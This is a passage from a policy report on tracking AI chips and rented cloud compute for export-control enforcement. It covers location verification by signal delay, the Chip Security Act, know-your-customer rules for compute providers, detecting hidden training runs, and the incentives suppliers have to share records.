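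Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the delay method through Erich Grunewald, co-author of the 2023 smuggling study. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a challenge to the chip, which returns a signed reply, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the distance to the chip is at most

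distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

or 150 kilometres for each millisecond of delay.

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,200 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere farther north in mainland China, but it could be in Singapore. If the chip spent 3 of the 8 milliseconds computing the signature, the true limit is 750 kilometres, but the checker can subtract only the time that the chip certainly needed. The limit would also be tighter if the checker could be sure that the whole route was optical fibre, because signals in fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

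An owner can slow a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A chip in Shanghai cannot produce an 8-millisecond reply to Kuala Lumpur, even through a relay in Malaysia, because the challenge still has to travel to Shanghai and back. A fast reply can therefore rule out a distant location, but a slow one doesn't prove that the owner has moved the chip. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip may be up to 6,000 kilometres away, or it may be next door on a congested network.

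Checking a chip's location by timing its signed reply works best when there is a landmark near each data centre and the nearest forbidden place is far away. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive the reply in under a millisecond to rule out China. That may be too little time for the chip to compute a signature, so officials might have to rely on visits instead.

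The more serious weakness is the private key. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. A small computer in Malaysia could hold the key and answer every challenge promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors can rely on this check against a government.

An owner can also disconnect the chip, so a failure to respond has to be a reason to ask questions, although chips go offline for ordinary reasons too. If 1% of a million registered chips were down for repairs on a given day, 10,000 would fail to respond. A sensible rule would be to ignore single chips and ask about whole servers that don't respond for several weeks.

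The remote checks look cheap, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found them more cost-effective than physical inspections. It recommends combining them with a small number of inspections. Renting 200 landmark servers at an assumed $300 a month each would cost roughly $720,000 a year, less than the price of three of the H100 servers in the case against Greg Lui. Secure software and the staff to investigate failed checks would probably cost more than renting the landmark servers.

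### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia privately demonstrated a location feature in late 2025. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the feature estimated where a chip was from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers would be able to choose whether to install the software. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available for free in 2026.

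When Nvidia's monitoring software was entirely voluntary, Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia later reportedly began requiring it for companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners, which get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026 it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software will let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

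Fleet Intelligence so far covers just over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the 7 million that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and Nvidia has sold many more since. The signed identity check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence supports the older Hopper chips without that check, and Nvidia doesn't list the even older A100. The check would therefore not have covered the A100, H100 and H200 chips in the Janford and Gatekeeper cases. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s, so the hardware may not be the obstacle for Hopper.

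The service also leaves much control with the customer. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from everyone who uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for a neocloud that fails to comply. Refusing to sell it more chips would be an obvious penalty, but Nvidia would lose revenue.

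Companies can have reasons to track chips even without a smuggling law. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that, according to two sources who spoke to Reuters, Google's parent Alphabet uses similar tracking to protect its own AI chips from theft.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to none in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that his was the last approval it needed and that it had changed very little. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill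 at that point, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law.

The committee's text of the act is looser than the tracking mandate that news reports often describe. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), facility inspections, company attestations or location signals could each satisfy this requirement, and Commerce would decide which.

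This choice matters because an attestation is a declaration by the company, so a version of the act that relied on attestations would add little to the forms that smugglers already falsify. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the text calls the inspections "periodic", which does not require them to be unannounced. The text also refers to techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, which could give Commerce a reason to accept whatever companies already do. ZDNet Korea reports that existing security practices can count, and that Commerce can waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

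The act would create some parts of a registry. Commerce would have to write rules for reporting unapproved movements of chips and changes of end user, and chipmakers would have to tell the government about credible signs of diversion. But these reports cover only things going wrong. A registry also needs a report of every ordinary sale, because otherwise BIS has nothing to compare those reports with.

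Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, cosponsors the act. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Such a system could stop a smuggled chip from working, whereas the present act would only help officials find it.

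### Registries for a treaty

The Chip Security Act would give one government information about American technology abroad. A treaty registry would also have to cover the chips inside the United States and those that China makes, and neither side would accept the other's entries without verification.

Scher and Thiergart ask how the American and Chinese governments could each check that the other was following an agreement. They propose locating all AI chips at a starting date, through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and then monitoring the chips. The inspections could start at once if governments agreed to them. Remote location checks would need new chips, or a second processor beside each existing one, but governments might prefer them because they can reveal a chip's general location without letting anyone into the building. Most of the other mechanisms they discuss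 need years of research. They also note that export controls make the task easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries.

Baker and colleagues want verification that works against a state determined to conceal a violation, but only for large-scale projects. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence, so that the failure of one would not be fatal. The layers that rely on staff, such as whistleblower programmes, could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and that some existing chips might be too insecure to keep. Registry entries based on a chip's signature therefore deserve less trust when the suspect is a government with its own chip laboratories than when it is a broker with simple tools.

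Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many significant agreements without speculative technology, although some would take a lot of preparation.

The proposal with the widest coverage is a draft treaty to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, written by Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An international body would track every new AI chip from manufacture through sale to installation. Governments would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (two ordinary servers) in declared and monitored facilities. This would remove most of the resellers through whom chips now disappear. But the treaty would also require governments to ban the largest training runs, and few seem ready to do that.

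A national registry could start much sooner than any of these. It could also give a treaty body years of past entries, which would help with the opening stock if the other governments had some way to test them.

### Objections and replies

The chip industry's main public objection has been feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put it in writing and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Nvidia has since announced compulsory tracking for some of its customers, so it is hard to argue that the basic technique is infeasible. It is still unclear whether the technique would withstand a serious attempt to fake a location, and nobody has published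 a large test.

*The Chip Security Act*, a supportive paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, acknowledges that software checks are easier to fake than checks built into tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large smuggling project would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive if a technician needs hours to extract each key, but less so if someone finds a software flaw that exposes the keys of a whole generation of chips at once.

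For the reasons above, cost is a weaker objection to the checks themselves, but companies would still have to pay to comply, and the benefit is disputed. According to The Vanguard USA, an Nvidia spokesperson said the diversion revealed by recent prosecutions was under 0.5%. That figure excludes undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's uncertain estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power.

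Buyers also worry that hackers could exploit a tracking feature, or that it could be used to turn off their chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the act, says the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the sentence it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. That would not stop a company from adding one. Fleet Intelligence can only observe, and Nvidia has published the code of the software that customers install, so they can check what it collects.

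Monitoring can leak information even without a backdoor. Lava found the 4,724 processors because their operators had left an Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet. It also found a flaw in the tool, since fixed by Nvidia, that let an outsider crash the monitoring. A registry would collect far more information in one place, and a list of every AI chip's location would be valuable to a spy or a thief. A stolen database would do less damage if it recorded only the country of each chip and the owner kept the street address until an inspector needed it.

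The surveillance objection depends partly on who is watching. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers, and the Chinese news agency Xinhua responded by calling the United States a surveillance empire, according to Garattoni's *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência*. An open registry with published rules is easier to defend than a tracker hidden in the packaging, but it would still give Washington a list of other countries' computing power. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Both measures would suit an international registry better than one that BIS ran alone.

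Chipmakers may also lose sales if foreign buyers prefer chips that do not report to an American company. But Baker and colleagues suggest that companies could sell more if governments could verify how a buyer uses its chips, because governments could then replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules. Congress is not currently offering that exchange. The same defence package would introduce tracking and also block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so Nvidia would face both.

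Chips already sold are the hardest problem, because a registry that records only newly made chips misses all of them. The Chip Security Act would cover an old chip only when someone moved or resold it. Nvidia has looked for ways to extend its location feature to Hopper and the A100's generation, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a secure add-on processor for existing chips in under two years. Both approaches need the owner's cooperation. A government could instead set a deadline for registering old chips and refuse repairs and resale for any that missed it. Legitimate owners would have good reason to comply, but smuggled chips in China would stay unregistered, and their owners already manage without Nvidia's repair service.

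## Can rented compute be traced through cloud providers?

A chip registry can be accurate and still not show who is using the chips. If a company in Shanghai rents servers in Jakarta, the chips stay in Jakarta, their registered owner is the Indonesian data centre, and an inspector will find every server where it should be. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) opens with an example in which the chip never moves and a customer in a restricted country logs in. To learn about that customer, an investigator has to ask the cloud provider.

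A cloud provider is in one respect a better source than a chip reseller, which may deal with a buyer only once. The provider bills its customer for months and can cut off service if the customer answers its questions poorly, though it would then lose that customer's monthly payments.

### What a provider records

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | How a hidden user can get round it |
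|---|---|---|
| Contract and identity papers | Which company opened the account | A front company or reseller signs |
| Ownership | The customer's parent and where it has its headquarters | Nominees hold the shares, or the provider never asks |
| Payments | Who pays, and from which bank | An intermediary pays |
| Chip-hours | How many chips of each model the customer rented, and for how long | The user spreads the work over several accounts |
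| Login addresses | The networks from which the customer's staff connect | Staff connect through another country |
| Network traffic | How much data moves between servers and out of the building | Encryption hides the content, though not the volume |
| Power use | How hard the chips are working, and whether the load has a regular rhythm | The user runs other work alongside |

None of these records shows which model a customer is training. To find out, the provider would have to read the customer's code, data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Contracts usually forbid this, and encryption may prevent it.

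Some providers don't have all the records in the table. A customer that rents whole servers often installs its own software on them, so the provider may have a bill and a power reading but no log of how busy the chips were. A company that supplies only floor space, electricity and cooling for a tenant's servers knows even less. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that such landlords may still be liable under US rules if a tenant or sub-tenant is a sanctioned user.

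Rented compute can pass through as many intermediaries as a chip can. A data centre may lease servers to a cloud company, which sells blocks of time to a reseller, which sells them to the real customer. As with chips, the investigator has to trace the sales one at a time.

### Know-your-customer rules for compute

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make compute providers find out who their customers are before renting to them, as banks must before moving money. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt most customers, and would adjust it as frontier models changed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones. The government would also need staff who could run and enforce the scheme, and agreements with other countries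 so that developers couldn't avoid it by renting abroad.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) treats cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Heim and co-authors suggest that a provider can often recognise a frontier developer from its order. A customer that wants a great many chips joined by a high-bandwidth network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. This is useful evidence because the customer can hardly leave out the network if the training depends on it.

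On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which grew out of a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. The rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report the use of their services for large AI training, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). It would also have let the Commerce Secretary exempt some providers and restrict customers from particular countries.

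Commerce is not known to have finalized the rule. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the processing of those comments as the latest step. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, also describes the rule as proposed, not enacted. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order in January 2025, which presumably made the part of the rule about AI training a lower priority.

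Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had applied many of the AI Diffusion Rule's know-your-customer conditions to particular countries and projects, although it was not enforcing the rule itself. A data centre might therefore have to check its customers under the terms of its chip deal, while another with the same chips would not.

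### What the November rule changed

For nearly twenty years, American companies had not treated selling computing power as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS had told them, in advice quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one.

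A rule that BIS issued in November 2026 requires a licence for chips in a data centre outside the United States if the data centre gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. As in BIS's controls on buying chips, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese.

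BIS anticipated several ways round the limit. Access through an intermediary counts, as National Law Review explains. Separate sites count together if they share work as one system. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also required if the remote access is used to train or supply models for a restricted company. Without that requirement, a friendly firm could rent the chips, train the model and hand it to the restricted company.

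One licence exemption depends on how the customer uses the servers, which the provider may be unable to see. No licence is needed if the data centre supplies a restricted company only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks videos for a social media user, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The system must be used for nothing else. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs chips for recommendations and also develops language models, so a provider that rents servers to it under the exemption has to know which of the two it is using them for.

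The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought regulating this kind of service required a new law. The act would let BIS license remote access to controlled items and punish breaches, much as it does for exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

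Congress may achieve much the same result in another way. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same pending defence bill as the Chip Security Act, has provisions meant to stop Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act, supports those provisions.

The November rule applies to exports and to later transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company can rent servers in Virginia without exporting anything. The unfinished 2024 rule would have covered such rentals by making the American provider identify its foreign customer. The closest known measure abroad is Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would show how much compute they have but not who rents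 it.

Nvidia reportedly told buyers that it would not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Similarly, BIS says its older rules already applied where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. A limit on the share does little to restrict a large provider. One with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 to Chinese firms and stay within Nvidia's limit, although that is about 65 times the amount for which BIS now requires a licence.

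### Which Chinese rentals were lawful?

Chinese companies have rented restricted chips both in the United States and abroad, and most of the reported deals appear to have been lawful at the time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the legal doubt to an October 2023 BIS rule. The rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this included chips the company would only rent. BIS now says the rule did cover them. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

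The clearest case is ByteDance's rental of advanced Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle, which became public in 2024. ServerNews' *Безоблачно*, a Russian-language article relaying trade press reports, describes the rental as a way to use the chips in the United States. Since the chips did not leave the country, there was apparently no export to license. The article also relays reports that Chinese companies had used restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services since at least 2023. These rentals were probably lawful for the same reason if the servers were in the United States, and under BIS's published advice if they were elsewhere.

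INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, is a harder case. According to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article relaying the Wall Street Journal, it got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the 32 GB200 systems only after finding the Chinese customer. Renting them out was lawful on the usual reading at the time. But if BIS is right about its 2023 rule, it matters that the operator bought the chips with a particular Chinese company in mind. The cluster would certainly need a licence today. At about 2.5 H100s per chip, the rate Epoch AI uses for this generation, it was seven or eight times the new threshold.

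Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their Qwen and Doubao language models in rented data centres in South-East Asia. On BIS's reading, whether that was lawful would depend on how much of each data centre they used and whether the operator had bought the chips for them. Public accounts give neither fact. The same goes for Megaspeed's Chinese customers. The US government has alleged that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* mentions the allegation without a date or a number of chips, so it is impossible to say which rules applied.

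### One training run, ten accounts

Suppose a developer wants to hide a training run of 10^26 operations, using chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips for the whole period. A single provider could hardly overlook a customer of that size, so the developer opens an account with each of ten providers, using a different front company for each. The prices below assume $2 per chip-hour.

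| | One provider's records | All ten accounts together |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Chip-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| Operations | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Cost | $14 million | $139 million |
| Dates | One 90-day rental | Ten rentals that start and end together |
| Owner or payer | A little-known company | Possibly the same parent or bank |

If the law requires providers to report training runs of 10^26 operations, a buyer can split a run of that size equally among ten providers, and each will see a customer at a tenth of the limit and report nothing. Pooling the providers' records would capture the whole run, but investigators would still have to work out which accounts belong together. If the pool held 400 rentals of similar size, there would be about 2.6 × 10^19 ways to pick ten of them, so investigators would have to start from something the accounts share, such as an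 owner, a bank, a login network or a set of dates.

The November rule would apply to any one of these accounts if the provider knew that the customer was Chinese, since 3,200 chips is more than four times the threshold. To stay under 750 chips in each, the developer would need at least 43 accounts. Each would need a front company with plausible owners and money, and one careless payment could connect several of these companies.

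### Why a training run is hard to split

The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results. Usually, each group of chips works on a different batch of data, then the groups combine their results before starting the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange involves about 2 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits a second between two data centres would take 160 seconds to carry that. If the computing in each step takes 20 seconds, the chips would be idle almost 90% of the time.

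Developers can reduce the delay by letting each site train alone for longer. With an exchange every 500 steps, the sites would compute for 10,000 seconds and then communicate for 160, losing less than 2% of their time. Such methods have worked on smaller models, though the resulting model may be somewhat worse or need extra training. Splitting a very large run is therefore difficult but not impossible, and it will probably get easier.

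It would also leave a trace in network traffic. Over 90 days, each of the ten accounts would send out at least 1.5 petabytes in bursts slightly less than three hours apart, with all ten sending at the same times. The providers could not read encrypted traffic, but they could see its size, timing and destination. Ten unrelated customers would be very unlikely to show the same pattern. A careful developer could obscure this pattern by compressing the data and sending it in a steady stream, so the absence of bursts would not clear a customer of suspicion.

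Scher and Thiergart note that a developer could also use several providers in turn. It could rent 32,000 chips from one provider for nine days, save the half-trained model, and continue with the next. Each provider would again record 6.9 million chip-hours, and the only large transfer would be the model itself. But few providers have 32,000 connected chips free when a developer needs them, and an order that large would attract attention. A reporting rule should therefore have two triggers, the number of connected chips a customer rents at once and the customer's total chip-hours, because a developer can keep either one low by increasing the other.

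Running a finished model is much easier to divide. Each request is separate, and a single server can often answer it, so a company could spread the same 69 million chip-hours over a thousand accounts with almost no traffic between them. Small experiments are also easy to spread out. A test on 100 chips for a week uses 16,800 chip-hours, so the chip-hours for the large run would be enough for about 4,100 such tests, none of which would stand out to a provider. Yet developers use these experiments to find better training methods, and some kinds of training now include long periods of running the model to produce attempts for it to learn from. Providers' records could therefore be useful for an agreement that limited only the largest runs, but they would help much less with one that tried to limit AI research in general.

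### Telling training from other work

A large account would be easier to judge if the provider could tell training from other work without reading the customer's data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists possible signs of frontier training: the number of chips, steady use near their maximum speed, and the pattern of messages between them. The chips or the network switches could supply these measurements.

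Early tests gave good results under easy conditions. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes classifiers, trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT, that distinguished AI jobs built on ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. Other researchers classified various kinds of computing about as accurately, some using only power draw. But most of these researchers ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than a cloud provider's customers would use, and did not disguise them as something else.

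In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested ways to disguise a chip's workload. They attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running one and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognise while the chip was updating the model's weights.

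The researchers then changed the training program in four ways to make it look like a model answering requests, and recorded 680 more samples. A detector prepared for evasion, but not for the specific trick being tested, caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four tricks. It did less well on the fourth, which a developer hiding its training would naturally choose.

A provider couldn't get these results from its ordinary records. The probe took 10 million readings a second, and the useful signals were mostly below about 20,000 cycles a second but still far too fast for a meter that records power once a second or once a minute. The experiment also covered a single chip, whereas a data centre mixes the loads of thousands. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to detect training at that larger scale, using a meter outside the chips to look for the slower, regular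 rise and fall in power that comes with each training step. It uses simulated power data because real measurements were not available, so how well the method would work in a real data centre is not yet known.

Even a 3% error rate would produce mostly false flags if few accounts are training large models. If providers screen 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are training large models, and the classifier is wrong about 3% of each group, it flags 97 of the 100 and 297 innocent accounts, so about three in four flags are false. Repeated measurements would remove some of these errors, but not those caused by innocent programs that resemble training. A flag is reason to question a customer, but the provider should have more evidence before cutting off access.

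Scher and Thiergart doubt that numerical precision, the number of digits a chip uses in its arithmetic, can separate training from running a model, because developers have trained large models at low precision. Watching for repeated changes to the model's weights in memory would be more direct, and they think engineers could develop this method in under three years. None of the tests described here involved distinguishing a recommender system from a language model, a distinction the November exemption depends on.

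### Privacy

Companies that would have had to carry out the 2024 proposal objected to it. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure firms, argued that the rule had no coherent definition of a cloud service, did not explain what an adequate identity check was, and did not account for how little some providers can find out about their customers. The unclear definition also raises a privacy problem, because if a rule meant for AI training covers ordinary web hosting, thousands of people with small websites have to hand over identity papers for no benefit.

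If a duty to identify customers applied only above a high threshold, it would fall almost entirely on companies and large institutions. Renting 750 chips for a year, for example, costs about $13 million at $2 per chip per hour. A provider would normally want to know who such a customer was anyway, if only to be sure of getting paid. But a developer can split its rentals across several accounts, and lowering the threshold to catch them brings in more customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. It seems better to keep the threshold fairly high and look for shared owners and payers among the accounts above it, even though a patient developer could keep each account below it.

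Usage records are more sensitive than identity papers. A rival who learned that a company had rented 30,000 connected chips for three months could guess that a new model was coming, and a government could use this information to favour its own firms. Providers already hold these records for billing, so the added risk comes mainly from copying them into a shared database. Monthly totals would be enough for most checks, and providers could share the hourly logs only when an investigator had a reason to ask for them.

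Identity checks do not require providers to read customers' code and data, which would be much more intrusive. When someone has to confirm the type of work, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip can prove a particular fact about a job without exposing the model or the data. A customer that claimed the recommender exemption might one day use this method to prove that it qualifies. Until then, the customer can show the provider some of its code, or the provider can accept the claim without proof.

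## Why would suppliers and governments share their records?

UN inspectors in Iraq could not force a foreign company to open its files, so they offered secrecy in return for help. Rolf Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM, decided not to name Iraq's foreign suppliers publicly. Hans Blix, the chief inspector in 2002, planned to cut the names from Iraq's new declaration before the ten non-permanent members of the Security Council saw it. He told reporters that if inspectors published the names, "they would never get another foreign supplier to give them any information," according to the Los Angeles Times.

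Governments were cautious too. UNMOVIC reports that states shared their most sensitive information about sales only once they were satisfied that the inspectors were keeping such information safe. A new inspectorate should therefore expect to receive the most sensitive records only after it has handled less sensitive ones for some time without a leak.

Some suppliers and governments still refused to say how much they had helped Iraq. Those who had known what they were selling had the most to hide. In the early 1980s, one foreign company tested artillery shells for Iraq with a filling that simulated chemical weapons. It then sold Iraq the parts for 50,000 shells and 25,000 rockets. UNMOVIC does not say whether that company later cooperated.

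Innocent sellers also had reason to worry. Ewen Buchanan of the UN's inspection office asked whether a company should be liable if it thought it was selling a fermenter to a brewer. A 1999 UN report accidentally named several suppliers, including an American company that had sold Iraq strains of anthrax and other germs in the 1980s, and the Los Angeles Times was still printing that company's name in 2002. Most of the deals Iraq declared were legal at the time, and Iraq had ordered some of its germ strains in the name of the University of Baghdad.

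A company could still be prosecuted even if its name was kept out of the newspapers. In April 1995, eight days after UNSCOM published its evidence about the growth media, a British MP asked which Western companies had supplied Iraq's biological materials. The minister, David Davis, declined to discuss what UNSCOM had told Britain about companies, but said any substantiated offence would be a matter for the courts (Hansard (1995)). A British company that had broken the law therefore had little to gain from talking.

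### The case for publicity

A seller that expects to be named publicly has a reason to check its customers. Publishing names also lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, outsiders still can't easily check how inspectors traced the growth media, because the suppliers' names are secret.

Outsiders have already helped trace chips. The research firm TechInsights discovered that one of Huawei's AI chips appeared to have come from TSMC's factories. TSMC reported the violation to the US authorities after TechInsights alerted it, according to Lawfare, but millions of chips had already gone to China. C4ADS and the New York Times have also used trade records to trace shipments, without any official powers.

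An AI inspectorate could publish quantities and its reasoning, as UNSCOM did in 1995, but withhold the names of sellers that cooperated. BIS has less need to promise American sellers secrecy because it can subpoena them. It also punishes foreign companies it cannot check by putting them on a public list. But it depends on goodwill nearly as much as UNSCOM did when it deals with a reseller in Malaysia or a server maker in Taiwan.

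### Who gains from sharing?

| Who holds the records | Reasons to share | Reasons to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Keeps its export licences and may avoid stricter laws | Earns as much from a diverted chip as from any other |
| Server maker | Protects its supply of chips | May depend on a few very large customers |
| Reseller | Fears that the maker will cut it off | The maker could use its customer list to sell to those customers directly |
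| Cloud provider | Needs approval for its next order of chips | Customers may prefer a provider that asks less |
| Exporting state | Wants its controls to work | Wants the export revenue, and may want to spare its companies embarrassment |
| Transit state | Wants to go on receiving chips | Earns money from the trade, and may face tighter controls if it admits to diversion |

Nvidia is paid when it sells a chip, wherever the chip ends up. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 466,000 chips to China by the end of 2025. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips would have brought in nearly $12 billion. Nvidia probably gained much less than that from the smuggling, because when chips were scarce it could have sold most of them to other buyers.

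A reseller can gain more directly from not knowing. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and Lawfare says BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of positive knowledge. The legal definition of knowledge is broader, but a seller will pay attention to whom BIS actually fines.

Suppose a reseller would earn $1 million on a $10 million order that it suspects is going to China, and the fine is twice the order's value. The sale is profitable on average if the chance of a fine is below 5%. If investigators discover a quarter of such sales but can prove knowledge in only a tenth of those, the chance of a fine is 2.5%, and a reseller that asks no questions can expect to gain $500,000. If BIS fined every seller it caught, whatever the seller knew, the same reseller could expect to lose $4 million. These estimates leave out prison and the loss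 of future supplies, which would deter some sellers even at 2.5%.

Exporting governments have mixed motives too. The White House's alliance with Nvidia and other technology companies helped stall earlier bills on chip exports, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. A government that wants its companies to dominate a market may not want to know how many of their sales were illegal.

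### Nvidia and its critics

Nvidia's public position has changed. It used to say that it could not track its products after selling them (PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*, relaying a Reuters report from May 2025). That August it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). Until the Justice Department brought charges in 2025, Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that there was no chip smuggling (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*). In October 2026 Nvidia still called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae.

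On 30 November, Nvidia announced compulsory tracking for foreign neoclouds and said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. It also created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to the chief executive and the board, and supported a law to authorise BIS's remote-access rules. In his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee three days later, Huang said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the US government (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

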